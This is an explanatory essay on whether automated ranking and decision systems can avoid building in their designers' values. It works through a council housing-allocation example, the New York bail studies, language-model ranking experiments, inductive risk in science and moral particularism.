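# Can value judgements be automated without building in the designer's values?

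## What it means to automate a value judgement

A value judgement is a judgement about what is good, right, fair or more important, rather than about what is or will be the case. People make value judgements whenever they rank applicants, options or answers, and computer programs now do a good deal of this ranking. The question is whether a program can do it without adopting the values of the people who built it. This question arises even when a council chooses a tenant for one flat, and it draws on moral philosophy, the philosophy of science and computer science.

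Suppose a council has one empty flat and a program that must rank two applicants for it. Applicant A has waited nine years in cramped but tolerable rooms. Applicant B has waited two years in a flat that is making a disabled child ill. Many councils use points for this. As Shelter's *Local authority allocation schemes* explains, a points scheme ranks people by points for different kinds of need, and often adds points for time on the list. Say that A's need earns 20 points, B's earns 60, and each year of waiting earns *w* points. A's total is 20 + 9*w* and B's is 60 + 2*w*, so A comes first whenever *w* is above about 5.7. With no change in either household's circumstances, B gets the flat by 70 to 65 if a year earns five points, and A gets it by 74 to 72 if a year earns six.

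The number *w* expresses a trade-off, meaning how much of one good a decision gives up for another. A system can apply a trade-off that nobody wrote down. A program that sorts applicants by registration date has no *w* in its code, but it ranks someone who has waited one day longer above someone else, however much greater the other's need. The designer is whoever sets how the system behaves, including the software firm, the council that deploys the program and, if the program learned from old cases, the officers who labelled them. A value default is the trade-off a system applies when the people affected have not chosen one. If A and B had no say over *w*, six points a year is a value default for them, and if they cannot find out what *w* is, it is a hidden value default.

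In England each council makes this choice. The Housing Act 1996, in the 2020 text of *Part VI Allocation of housing accommodation*, requires every local housing authority to have a scheme for determining priorities, including who takes the decisions. Groups including homeless people and people in overcrowded housing must get "reasonable preference". Under the government's guidance, *Framing an allocation scheme*, councils may weight these groups unequally and add their own factors. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Social housing allocation* (2020), only a minority of areas gave priority to working households, and officers elsewhere generally felt that doing so conflicted with their aims on equality and homelessness. These decisions affect many households. In March 2019, 1.16 million were on waiting lists, compared with 314,000 lettings in the year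 before.

In *R (on the application of Ahmad) v London Borough of Newham* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether a council could give homes to the households that had waited longest rather than those in greatest need. Mr Ahmad lived with his wife and four children, one of whom had serious physical disabilities, in a two-bedroom flat. The family had been on Newham's list since August 1999. Newham made direct offers to a small group of very acute cases and opened most of its other flats to bids. When several households in the statutory groups bid for the same flat, it went to the one that had been in that category longest. Two lower courts held the scheme unlawful because it did not put the neediest of these households first, but the Lords disagreed. Lord Scott saw "the absence of any subjective evaluation" as a merit of using waiting time, and Lord Neuberger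 thought that sorting people into several bands of need would be "much more based on value judgment".

They were right about the officer at the desk, who only has to compare two dates. Comparing dates is a systematisable judgement, one that a stated or learned procedure can reproduce reliably once its goal is fixed. But somebody at Newham had to decide that dates should settle the matter, and that was a value judgement about whose claim counts for more. Lord Neuberger came close to conceding this when he wrote that a reasonable authority could regard a long wait as very significant. In the same case, Baroness Hale said that giving one factor more weight means giving the others less, which she took as a reason for judges to leave the weighing to the council. Because the council makes the value judgement once, in advance, for everybody, the officer doesn't have to make it in each case.

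### Three questions

Discussions of automated judgement tend to conflate three questions: whether a machine can produce value judgements at all, whether it can do so without the designer's values, and whether anyone should delegate these judgements to a machine.

Experiments can partly answer whether a machine can make value judgements. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models compare homeless households in St. Louis two at a time, based on their questionnaire answers. An algorithm then turned the comparisons into a full ranking. Two runs of the same model on the same households often produced very different rankings. The correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, lay between 0.03 and 0.48. Correlations with the official vulnerability scores ran from about −0.20 to 0.22. To protect confidentiality, the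 researchers used only two small models from 2024 that could run on their own machines, so these results are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, is more useful for keeping the questions apart because it tests consistency without needing a right answer to compare against. A judge who puts A above B, B above C and C above A has produced a circular triad, and no ranking can respect all three verdicts. The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max, where *T* is the number of circular triads and *T*max is the largest number possible for that many applicants. It is 1 for a judge who produces no circular triads and 0 for one who produces as many as possible. The researchers also compared whole rankings from one run to the next. On data from homeless services and emergency departments, a Llama model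 had the best ζ, while a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings. They add that neither measure can detect "a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way". For example, a program that ranked applicants alphabetically by surname would get a perfect score on both.

A machine may be perfectly reliable and still leave open whose values it applies. In one of their 2025 experiments, Pokharel and colleagues showed eight models ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get the scarcer, more intensive housing. In one condition, the models were given only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again. GPT-3.5 favoured the household at higher risk in about 94% of its choices, while the other seven models leaned towards the household at lower risk. Each model was highly consistent, and all of them had the same facts. Lay people in an earlier version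 of the experiment had also divided between putting the most vulnerable first and seeking the best expected outcome. The experiment did not establish where each model's leaning came from. Training text, later tuning and the wording of the prompt are all possible sources, but nobody who might have needed the housing had chosen the leaning.

Whether anyone should automate such judgements is a separate question, and a good answer to the other two would not settle it. Judges in common law systems shape the law as well as apply it, and *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, a position paper on automating judges, holds that ethical difficulties would remain even if models reached human-level ability. Conversely, a council might automate its housing waiting list knowing that the values in it are its own, and see nothing wrong with that, since setting housing priorities is its job.

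### From "is" to "ought"

The classic reason to doubt that a program could get its trade-off from the facts comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he observed that writers on morality start with claims about what is the case and then move, without remark, to claims about what ought to be. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that the second kind of claim could be deduced from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that the dominant twentieth-century reading takes this as a thesis of logic, that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. The philosopher R. M. Hare called it "Hume's Law". In the housing case, "B's child is ill and A has waited seven years longer" does not entail "B should have the flat". The inference needs a further premise, that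 illness of this kind outweighs seven years of waiting, and that premise is itself the value judgement. Some interpreters read Hume more modestly. On one such reading, he rules out only strict demonstration, and moral conclusions may still rest on good probable arguments. On another, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire moral ideas in the first place, but can afterwards reach particular moral conclusions from facts about what causes those feelings. These modest readings leave open the possibility that a machine could reach moral conclusions if it learned enough about people.

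### The case for keeping value judgements with people

In 2019, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethics in public office, asked for evidence on artificial intelligence. *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated* (Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave, 2019), submitted in reply, proposes that public bodies should not let an AI system, without human oversight, make or substantially contribute to decisions that rest on potentially controversial value judgements. It also proposes that they make those judgements explicit and, as far as possible, have the relevant human decision-makers validate them.

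They use "value judgement" to mean a concrete, practical judgement of the ethical worth of a course of action. It covers which ends to aim at, which means are acceptable, and how to balance competing considerations. In their healthcare example, getting the best overall health from a fixed budget is a worthy end, but withdrawing all care from patients who are unlikely to recover would be an unacceptable means to it, even if overall health improved. A hospital that rules this out still has to decide how much efficiency to give up for equity. They think no ethical theory can be applied like a formula to decide this, so someone who knows the context has to judge.

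Nyrup and colleagues' most useful observation is that a system can rely on value judgements its designers never specified. Suppose a hospital program is instructed only to maximise overall health outcomes. It might move resources from the seriously ill to patients with milder complaints because that cures more people. The designers never specified whether this was acceptable, but Nyrup and colleagues argue that the system implicitly relies on the judgement that it is, because only someone who shared that judgement could accept the output. They make the same point about a policing program. If it sends officers wherever arrests are most likely to end in successful prosecutions, it may favour street crime over financial fraud, which is harder to detect and prosecute. The program's output is a list of places to patrol, which doesn't show that fraud has been given lower priority.

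The submission's main reason for leaving these judgements to people is legitimacy. Reasonable people disagree about what is ethically acceptable, and public institutions such as elections, consultations and courts exist partly to identify value judgements that citizens can accept as a basis for common action even when they disagree with them. Officials have a duty to carry out judgements with that kind of backing. A trade-off hidden in software has not been through any such process. This argument would apply even to a program with excellent moral judgement, and it is stronger than the claim about formulas, which the submission mostly asserts.

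The proposal is fairly permissive, despite its title. It allows a council to run its waiting list by computer if the council has openly adopted the rule and someone checks that the program follows it. Nyrup and colleagues suggest that openness about values may be easier to achieve than a full causal explanation of a complex system, since it depends largely on judgements that designers and developers have made. This works for *w*, but much less well for the hospital program, because its designers never noticed the trade-off and so could hardly have published it.

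### The argument in four premises

These materials combine into a general argument that a designer's values are hard to keep out:

1. A system that ranks options applies some trade-off between the goods at stake.
2. Facts and data alone do not fix that trade-off.
3. The designer settles what they leave open, by choice or by omission.
4. The people affected seldom see the trade-off or revise it.

So the designer's values become the default.

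In the conclusion, "the designer's values" must mean the values that the designers' decisions and oversights put into operation. These may differ from what the designers sincerely believe, since those who made the hospital program might be appalled by what it does. Each premise can also be denied, and each denial would offer a different way to avoid the conclusion.

Someone who rejects the claim that ranking always involves a trade-off might give the machine only tasks that involve none. The program would predict how long B's child will stay ill or when the next flat will fall vacant, and a person would do the ranking. This works only if predictions are themselves free of values. Philosophers who write about inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, dispute that, because the seriousness of such an error depends on values. The program might instead rank only pairs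 in which one applicant has both waited longer and needs the flat more, or it might draw lots.

A more ambitious response is to deny that facts and data leave the trade-off open. If there are truths about what matters, and a capable enough system could find them, it would not need to rely on anyone's values. Or the relevant facts might be about people, and enough evidence of what A, B and their neighbours choose and say might reveal the trade-off they would endorse. One obstacle to both versions is that some cases may be hard choices, in which neither claim is better and the two are not equal either.

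The gap might instead be real, and someone other than the designer might fill it. Parliament could set *w*, the council's tenants could vote on it, or, if the system serves one person, that person could set it. The designer would then build the procedure for choosing *w* without choosing its value.

Finally, the people affected might be able to see the trade-off and change it, though how far they can varies greatly between systems. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group whose report Local Government Lawyer covered, claims that commercial confidentiality often keeps people from knowing how council algorithms could be influencing decisions about them. That claim covers a range of systems, some of them built to assess risk, and housing lists are much more open. According to *Framing an allocation scheme*, English applicants have a right to general information about how the council is likely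 to treat their application, and a right to have certain decisions reviewed. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Haringey (25 010 698)* states that the council generally orders bidders by level of priority and by when they joined the register, so A would have little trouble learning that rule. To change it, A would have to persuade the council, because a review looks at the decision in A's own case, and the same guidance reminds councils that courts should be very slow to call a lawful scheme irrational.

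## Separating predictions from judgements of worth

The most common proposal for keeping a designer's values out of an automated decision is to have the machine make predictions and people decide how good or bad each possible result would be.

### Prediction and payoffs

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) formalise this proposal in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, starting from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. The payoff *u*(*x*, θ) is how good or bad the result of doing *x* is when the state is θ. A prediction *s* changes how probable each state is. The best action has the highest expected payoff, which is the sum over all states of *u*(*x*, θ) × *P*(θ | *s*).

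Textbooks treat *u* as known, but Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know it. They call the process of working it out "judgement", and it takes time and effort. In their first example, a bank has to approve or refuse a card payment. The choice would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief. In their radiology example, a machine gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to do a biopsy depends on what it would be worth in each case, which the scan doesn't show.

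Some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. People already know how useful an umbrella is at each level of rain, so they just have to check the forecast.

A small version of Agrawal and colleagues' model shows why a forecast may be worthless without the payoffs. Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. Leaving the condition alone is worth 6 either way. An operation is worth 10 if the patient would value the result and 0 if not. The patient hasn't yet thought about this, and for each condition treats the two answers as equally likely. On average the operation is then worth 5, so the patient leaves things alone and gets 6. A perfect test that identifies the condition changes nothing, because the operation still looks to be worth 5. If the patient instead thinks through both conditions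 but has no test, the operation makes sense only when it would be worthwhile in both, and the average payoff rises to 7. With the test and the thinking together it rises to 8. (These numbers assume that thinking is free. In the full model it causes delay, and one benefit of prediction is that nobody has to think about conditions the patient doesn't have.)

In the model, only people can judge. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable because, outside some simple experiments, AI systems had no way to work out the payoffs people have in their heads. But they also say that judgement "can be encoded in machine behavior". On their account, self-driving cars became possible because prediction improved and because someone could already describe what a car should do in each situation. They add that when prediction gives people more occasions to use their judgement, firms also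 get more chances to study that judgement and program it. The machine then applies the payoffs, much as Newham's officers compared dates, and nobody considers them case by case.

An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), is less reassuring about who ends up deciding. It leaves a decision to human judgement when nobody can code the objective. Philosophers who hold that no finite set of rules captures what a person of good judgement would decide, a thesis called uncodifiability, would expect many such decisions. Yet in the paper's model, people hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have made those decisions better.

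### From a probability to a decision

We can write the division of labour as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will reoffend if a judge releases them before trial. Let *c*₁ be the harm of acting wrongly, by detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and *c*₂ the harm of wrongly failing to act, by releasing someone who does reoffend. Suppose for now that correct decisions do no harm.

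Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*₁. Release is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pc*₂. Detention is the cheaper choice when

*pc*₂ > (1 − *p*)*c*₁, which rearranges to *p* > *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Suppose a defendant has a 0.3 risk of reoffending. If wrongful release and wrongful detention are equally bad, the threshold for detention is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the judge should release. If wrongful release is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the judge should detain. The decision changes when wrongful release is about 2.3 times as bad. Two judges could therefore accept the same 0.3 and still disagree, and no improvement in the forecast would settle their disagreement.

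The formula can also be used to work out how bad each mistake is assumed to be from the cut-off. Recommending detention above a cut-off of 0.2 implies that a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, even if the program's designer never considered that ratio. Much standard software that sorts cases into two classes uses a cut-off of 0.5 unless someone changes it. A designer who leaves it there has set a value default that counts both mistakes as equally bad.

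Even the simplifying assumption that correct decisions do no harm involves a moral judgement. A defendant who would have reoffended still loses liberty, and perhaps a job, by being in jail. Suppose wrongful release does 3 units of harm and wrongful detention does 1. The formula gives a threshold of 0.25, so the defendant with a 0.3 probability of reoffending stays in jail. Now suppose that detention does 1 unit of harm whoever the defendant is. Detaining then does 1 unit of harm for certain, while releasing does an expected 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the judge should release. The forecast is the same in both cases, and the decision changes only because time in jail now counts as a harm to people who would have reoffended.

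### The New York bail study

The best-known test of the proposal is a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City by Kleinberg, Ludwig and three co-authors. They had records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and they trained an algorithm to predict misconduct from information such as the current charge and criminal record. They then asked what would have happened if the algorithm's predictions had determined who went to jail.

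The researchers could only observe what released defendants did. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so a simple comparison between judges and the algorithm would be unfair to one or the other. But cases reach New York judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers therefore took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all on record, and had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare the results with the stricter judge's own, without guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

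A separate simulation estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar people who had been released. In it, using the algorithm's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, rather than offences such as robbery. Failure to appear was the outcome New York's judges were supposed to consider, and *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) likewise describes release decisions there as based on predictions of it.

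The two estimates come from the same predictions, and choosing between them is a value judgement. A city could have fewer missed court dates, far fewer people in jail, or some of each. The algorithm can be used to work out which combinations are possible, but not to decide how many missed hearings are worth one person's month in jail.

Kleinberg and his co-authors themselves warned that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence in particular, or racial inequity. An algorithm could then forecast missed hearings better than judges do and still make worse decisions by the judges' own standards. The researchers call this omitted-payoff bias. They checked for it where they could, and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible alongside smaller racial disparities. These checks are reassuring about the payoffs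 they cover. But a judge who released a mother because her children had nobody else to look after them was acting on a payoff that the court data may not record, and in the study that release could look like a bad prediction.

Later work on the same city has the same difficulty. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a study in which Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct risk from defendants' characteristics. The article misreports this share of judges as a 20% gain in accuracy from replacing judges with algorithms. It also reports his caution that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, because that depends on the goals of the criminal justice system.

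The evidence for the first half of the proposal is fairly strong. Judges are not especially good at this kind of forecasting, and an algorithm can probably do better. Whether better forecasts lead to better decisions depends on payoffs that the study could only partly measure.

### The objection from inductive risk

Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have disputed that the forecast itself is a plain matter of fact. Their argument is about scientists, but it applies to programs with little change. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson sets it out in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* and applies it to machine learning.

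Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as scientists. His first premise is that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. His second is that how strong the evidence must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be", in an ethical sense. Accepting a hypothesis therefore takes a value judgement, and Rudner thought that accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.

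In Johnson's adaptation of his example, an engineer should demand much more confidence before certifying a batch of belt buckles for seat belts than before certifying one for trousers. By the threshold formula, if passing a bad batch of seat-belt buckles is 999 times as bad as scrapping a good one, the engineer should accept "this batch is sound" only when its probability is above 0.999. If passing a bad batch of trouser buckles is four times as bad, 0.8 is enough. Her machine-learning version is a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but a car that has to avoid pedestrians needs near-perfect accuracy.

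Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence and leave decisions to whoever has to act. This is the prediction-payoff split, proposed for scientists decades before it was proposed for algorithms. Johnson notes that a maker of risk scores could defend them the same way. American courts use a program called COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending, and its guide for practitioners puts the score in the first of five steps, before anyone interprets it or makes a plan. A judge might use a score to set bail, and another official might use the same score to decide who gets help. Errors have different consequences in the two uses, so it seems odd to treat those consequences as part of the score.

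Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the right degree of confidence is 0.3, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey's defenders answer that being 30% confident is a state of mind and involves no act of acceptance. Their critics reply that real scientists don't think in precise probabilities and have to settle on a figure, which is close to accepting a claim. Johnson observes that this last point may be weaker against machines, because a program might come much closer than a person to the ideal reasoner who just updates probabilities by the rules. She leaves open how close it could come without values getting into the model.

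For a program used on real defendants, though, Rudner can be right even if nobody settles what a degree of confidence is. Whoever decided that the model was good enough to use accepted, on incomplete evidence, a claim about its accuracy, and how much testing was enough depended on how much harm its errors would do. A maker of office lighting could reasonably stop testing much sooner than a maker of bail software.

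### Values before the probability

In work published from 2000 onwards, the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the objection by arguing that scientists face inductive risk while they are still producing the evidence. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed. Pathologists make this choice before anyone calculates a probability, so scientists can't avoid it by following Jeffrey's advice to report only probabilities.

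Bail data would contain borderline slides of their own. Suppose a defendant misses a morning hearing and turns up that afternoon. Whoever labels the records has to say whether this was a failure to appear, and the label affects every later score. (The choice of what to predict in the first place, and of how to measure fairness between groups, raises the same problem on a larger scale.)

Douglas also argued that experts have more responsibility because people act on what they say. Johnson thinks this argument is stronger for programs, which may reach far more people than any one scientist. She cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings, often with larger sentencing disparities for marginalised groups. If judges treat a score as an instruction, its maker can't easily disown the consequences by saying the score was only a probability.

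Johnson extends the argument to the design of the learning program. One of her examples is the loss function, the rule that sets how heavily each kind of error counts during training. Designers want it to approximate the real harm of a wrong prediction, and there are many ways to measure harm. The argument clearly holds for programs that output a decision, but less clearly for programs that output probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the usual loss functions for estimating probabilities all lead to the true frequency of the outcome among people who match a given description. With limited data or a rigid model, as in real bail tools, they can give different answers because each puts the unavoidable errors in a different place.

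The designer also has to choose which facts the tool uses to describe people. Suppose that among 100 defendants, 50 have a 0.1 risk of reoffending and 50 have a 0.5 risk. A simple tool that can't distinguish the two groups gives everyone a score of 0.3, while a finer tool gives each group its own score. Both tools are accurate in the sense that the proportion of people with a given score who reoffend matches that score. But a judge who detains anyone scoring above 0.2 would detain all 100 defendants using the simple tool and release 50 of them using the finer one, despite weighing the harms of detention and reoffending the same way in both cases. Everybody would prefer the finer tool if it had no drawbacks, but it may require questions about a defendant's health or family, and somebody has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the intrusion.

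Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found a related problem in the New York data. Conventional bail algorithms learn only from defendants whom judges released. The information fed into such an algorithm may also differ systematically between white and Black defendants who have the same real potential for misconduct, which makes its predictions discriminatory. The researchers show that designers can measure and remove these differences. The problem is therefore partly technical and can be fixed by technical means, but a designer has to look for it and believe that defendants with equal potential for misconduct should be treated alike.

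Johnson's more radical argument draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who doubts that anyone can separate scientific preferences that serve truth from political ones. Defenders of value-free science usually allow scientists to prefer theories that are simple or fit accepted ones, because they think these preferences serve truth. But what counts as suitably simple depends on the setting, and in a society that treats one group as the standard case, the simple theory may leave everyone else out. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien. American regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning.

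The example supports a narrower conclusion than Johnson draws from it. The recommended dose rested on a wrong estimate of how much of the drug would remain in women's blood, and a researcher with no political views could have discovered the error from facts alone. Values help to explain why nobody looked for it for two decades, and they affect which errors are worth paying to find. That is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks of a prediction as neutral, because every developer has a limited budget for finding errors. But it doesn't show that the 0.3 itself expresses a preference between jail and release.

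### How much of the separation survives

Johnson concludes that the kinds of algorithms people actually use cannot be value-free even in principle. She allows that a restricted ideal might survive for programs that only assign probabilities, but points out that most programs also classify people, which that ideal does not permit. This second point probably matters more for the proposal to divide the work, because a developer who wants to leave the payoffs to others has to provide the probability without classifying anyone.

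New York's own release tool makes recommendations as well as predictions. According to the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, it scores defendants on a 25-point scale using eight weighted factors, then makes a recommendation. Its creators projected that it would recommend release without conditions for 86.7% of Black defendants, 89.7% of Hispanic defendants and 90.7% of white defendants. Those percentages depend on both the forecasts and where someone set the cut-off. The cut-off is a value judgement built into the tool, but if it is public, people can argue about it, which is an advantage over a judge's unspoken one.

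The same tool also shows an advantage of separating predictions from judgements of worth. In April 2019 the state legislature barred judges from setting bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies and required them to release those defendants. Lawmakers had in effect decided that no forecast could justify bail for these charges. The researchers reported that, after slight adjustments, the tool still predicted accurately under this law and under another that expunged some old marijuana convictions. An elected body could therefore change how courts responded to risk without anyone having to rebuild the forecast. A program that learns directly from judges' past decisions mixes forecasts and payoffs together, so a legislature would have much more trouble changing one without the other.

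Someone who receives a probability won't necessarily apply their own values to it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, distinguish two things that people call judgement: setting preferences and checking a system's output. The evidence they review on checking is discouraging. In one experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. A survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies ask of them. This evidence is mostly about whether people catch mistakes, and someone who is bad at that could still know quite well how they weigh a missed hearing against a month in jail. But a judge who simply follows the score doesn't weigh them, so the cut-off that came with the tool determines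 the decision.

The split is also useful only to the extent that the decision depends on a forecast. Bail decisions depend a good deal on an uncertain future event, which a machine can try to predict. The council choosing between A and B already knows most of what matters about them, and even with a perfect forecast of the child's illness, it would still have to choose *w*, the points for each year of waiting.

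## Whether values can be written as rules or learned from examples

When a council chooses *w*, it expresses a value judgement as a number that a program can apply to every applicant. Several philosophers doubt that anyone can do this for values in general. They think a person of good judgement knows more about what matters than any set of rules contains, so a program that follows the rules will eventually give a flat to the wrong household.

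### Applying a rule takes judgement

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant pointed out in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that applying a rule takes judgement, which further rules cannot replace. A rule covers cases of a certain kind, and whoever uses it has to tell whether a case is of that kind. A second rule might help, but then they have to tell whether that rule applies, and so on without end, so at some point somebody must simply judge. Kant thought judgement was a talent people could practise but not learn from instructions, and that a doctor or a judge might know all the rules of the profession and still misapply them.

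Suppose the council's scheme gives 60 points for "serious medical need", and an officer has to decide whether B's child qualifies. The council might add a rule that a need is serious if a doctor confirms that the home is making a diagnosed condition worse. Then B's doctor writes that the damp "may be contributing". The council can add another rule for that phrase, but next month another doctor will word it differently.

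To end the regress, something must apply a rule without consulting another, but it doesn't have to be a person. If the program's instruction is to add 60 points when the record shows two hospital admissions in a year, the hardware carries it out and the regress stops there. However, the council has then replaced the question it cared about with one a machine can answer, and a child whose parents have worked hard to keep her out of hospital gets none of those points.

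Kant was not arguing against principles, since his own moral theory rests on one. In *Universalism and particularism*, O'Neill (1998) writes that defenders of universal principles think people use judgement along with those principles. She adds that neither these defenders nor their opponents have found it easy to explain how judgement works.

### Uncodifiability

John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules can capture good judgement. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he writes that one knows what to do "by being a certain kind of person", one who sees situations in a distinctive way, and not by applying universal principles.

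Imagine that an officer who has allocated flats for twenty years tries to write down everything she considers. Her draft puts B first because B's current flat is making the child ill. Then she learns that B's mother lives next door and looks after the child every night, and that the vacant flat is ten miles away. She changes her mind and amends the draft. McDowell claims that however careful she is, another case will turn up in which following the draft mechanically strikes her as wrong.

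McDowell supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add two and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. The pupil could also misread any formula the teacher offers to correct him. McDowell concludes that people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, not because each has a formula in their head.

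Philosophers who defend moral principles, known as generalists, reply that someone who sees the answer straight away can still be relying on a principle. People can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without thinking of a rule, although grammar has rules. The officer may be following principles she can't state.

The Wittgenstein example also fails as an argument against automation, because any problem it shows would apply to every concept, including adding two, which a pocket calculator does perfectly well. This objection doesn't apply to McDowell's prediction about the officer's draft, because moral codes, unlike arithmetic, keep producing exceptions. But the prediction is based on experience with such codes, not on a proof.

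### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, offers an explanation of why the exceptions keep coming in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Particularism is the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. Dancy distinguishes absolute principles, on which every act of a certain type is wrong whatever else is true of it, from contributory ones, on which a feature always counts against an act but other features may outweigh it. Contributory principles leave room for real conflict between reasons, but absolute ones don't, because if two of them clash over one act, one must be false. A points scheme is a set of contributory principles with numbers attached, since each year of waiting adds the same *w* to anyone's total.

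Dancy denies that reasons are this regular. He argues that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or may count against it, a view he calls the holism of reasons. Having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but it may not be for someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises. Wiping a man's brow is normally considerate, but if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody, his discomfort gives nobody a reason to wipe it. The same is true of reasons for belief. Something's looking red is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

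A's nine years on the list can also count for or against A, depending on why A is still waiting. They count in A's favour if A bid for every suitable flat and lost. But if A turned down eight good flats, the years may count for nothing, or even suggest that A's present rooms are comfortable enough for somebody else to go first. In that case, multiplying nine by *w* would be a mistake whatever value the council had chosen for *w*.

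A designer could reply by patching the rule so that years count only for applicants who have refused no suitable offer. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, describes the common view that principles may need sharpening to deal with exceptions, such as hurting an attacker in self-defence, but that the correct versions will be close to the originals. Dancy objects that the patching has no obvious end, and that the patch is not itself a reason. Having refused no offers doesn't count in A's favour, but only allows the nine years to count. This second objection matters to a philosopher who wants to know what makes an act right, but much less to a programmer, whose code can check the condition whether or not it is a reason.

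Some generalists accept holism and still defend principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that what determines whether a consideration counts as a reason may be a finite set of conditions that work in regular ways. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add that people could hardly learn to handle new cases without such a pattern. Richard Holton builds the exceptions into the principle, so that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one. Holton's version may well be true, but it would be of little use to a program, because the hard part is checking that nothing else matters. McKeever and Ridge's argument is more promising for automation, but it doesn't show whether anyone could write the pattern down.

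### Words such as "cruel"

Philosophers call concepts such as "cruel", "rude" and "considerate" thick because they both describe and evaluate an act. "Wrong" is a thin concept because it evaluates an act without describing it in much detail.

Suppose the council instructs its program never to allocate flats in a way that is cruel to a child. A programmer then has to define cruelty in neutral terms. If cruelty means knowingly causing pain, a nurse is cruel when she cleans a burn. Requiring a wish to cause pain is too narrow, because leaving B's child in the damp flat for another winter might be cruel even though nobody at the council wishes the child any harm. McDowell suspects that the acts people call cruel may share no feature that someone could identify without understanding why people condemn them. If so, someone without that understanding couldn't apply the word to new cases.

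R. M. Hare and others reply that "cruel" combines a description with a condemnation, and that the description may simply be complicated. An outsider who had read enough examples might then predict the next use of the word without condemning anything. Dancy raises a different problem. He thinks a situation occasionally calls for a cruel response. If he is right, even a perfect detector of cruelty wouldn't give the council a reliable rule.

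### Learning without rules

Kant thought examples were valuable because they sharpen judgement where rules no longer help. Dancy gives a similar account of moral learning. He suggests that an experienced person knows the different ways cruelty or a promise can matter morally, just as a competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder" without needing a core meaning of "and" that covers both.

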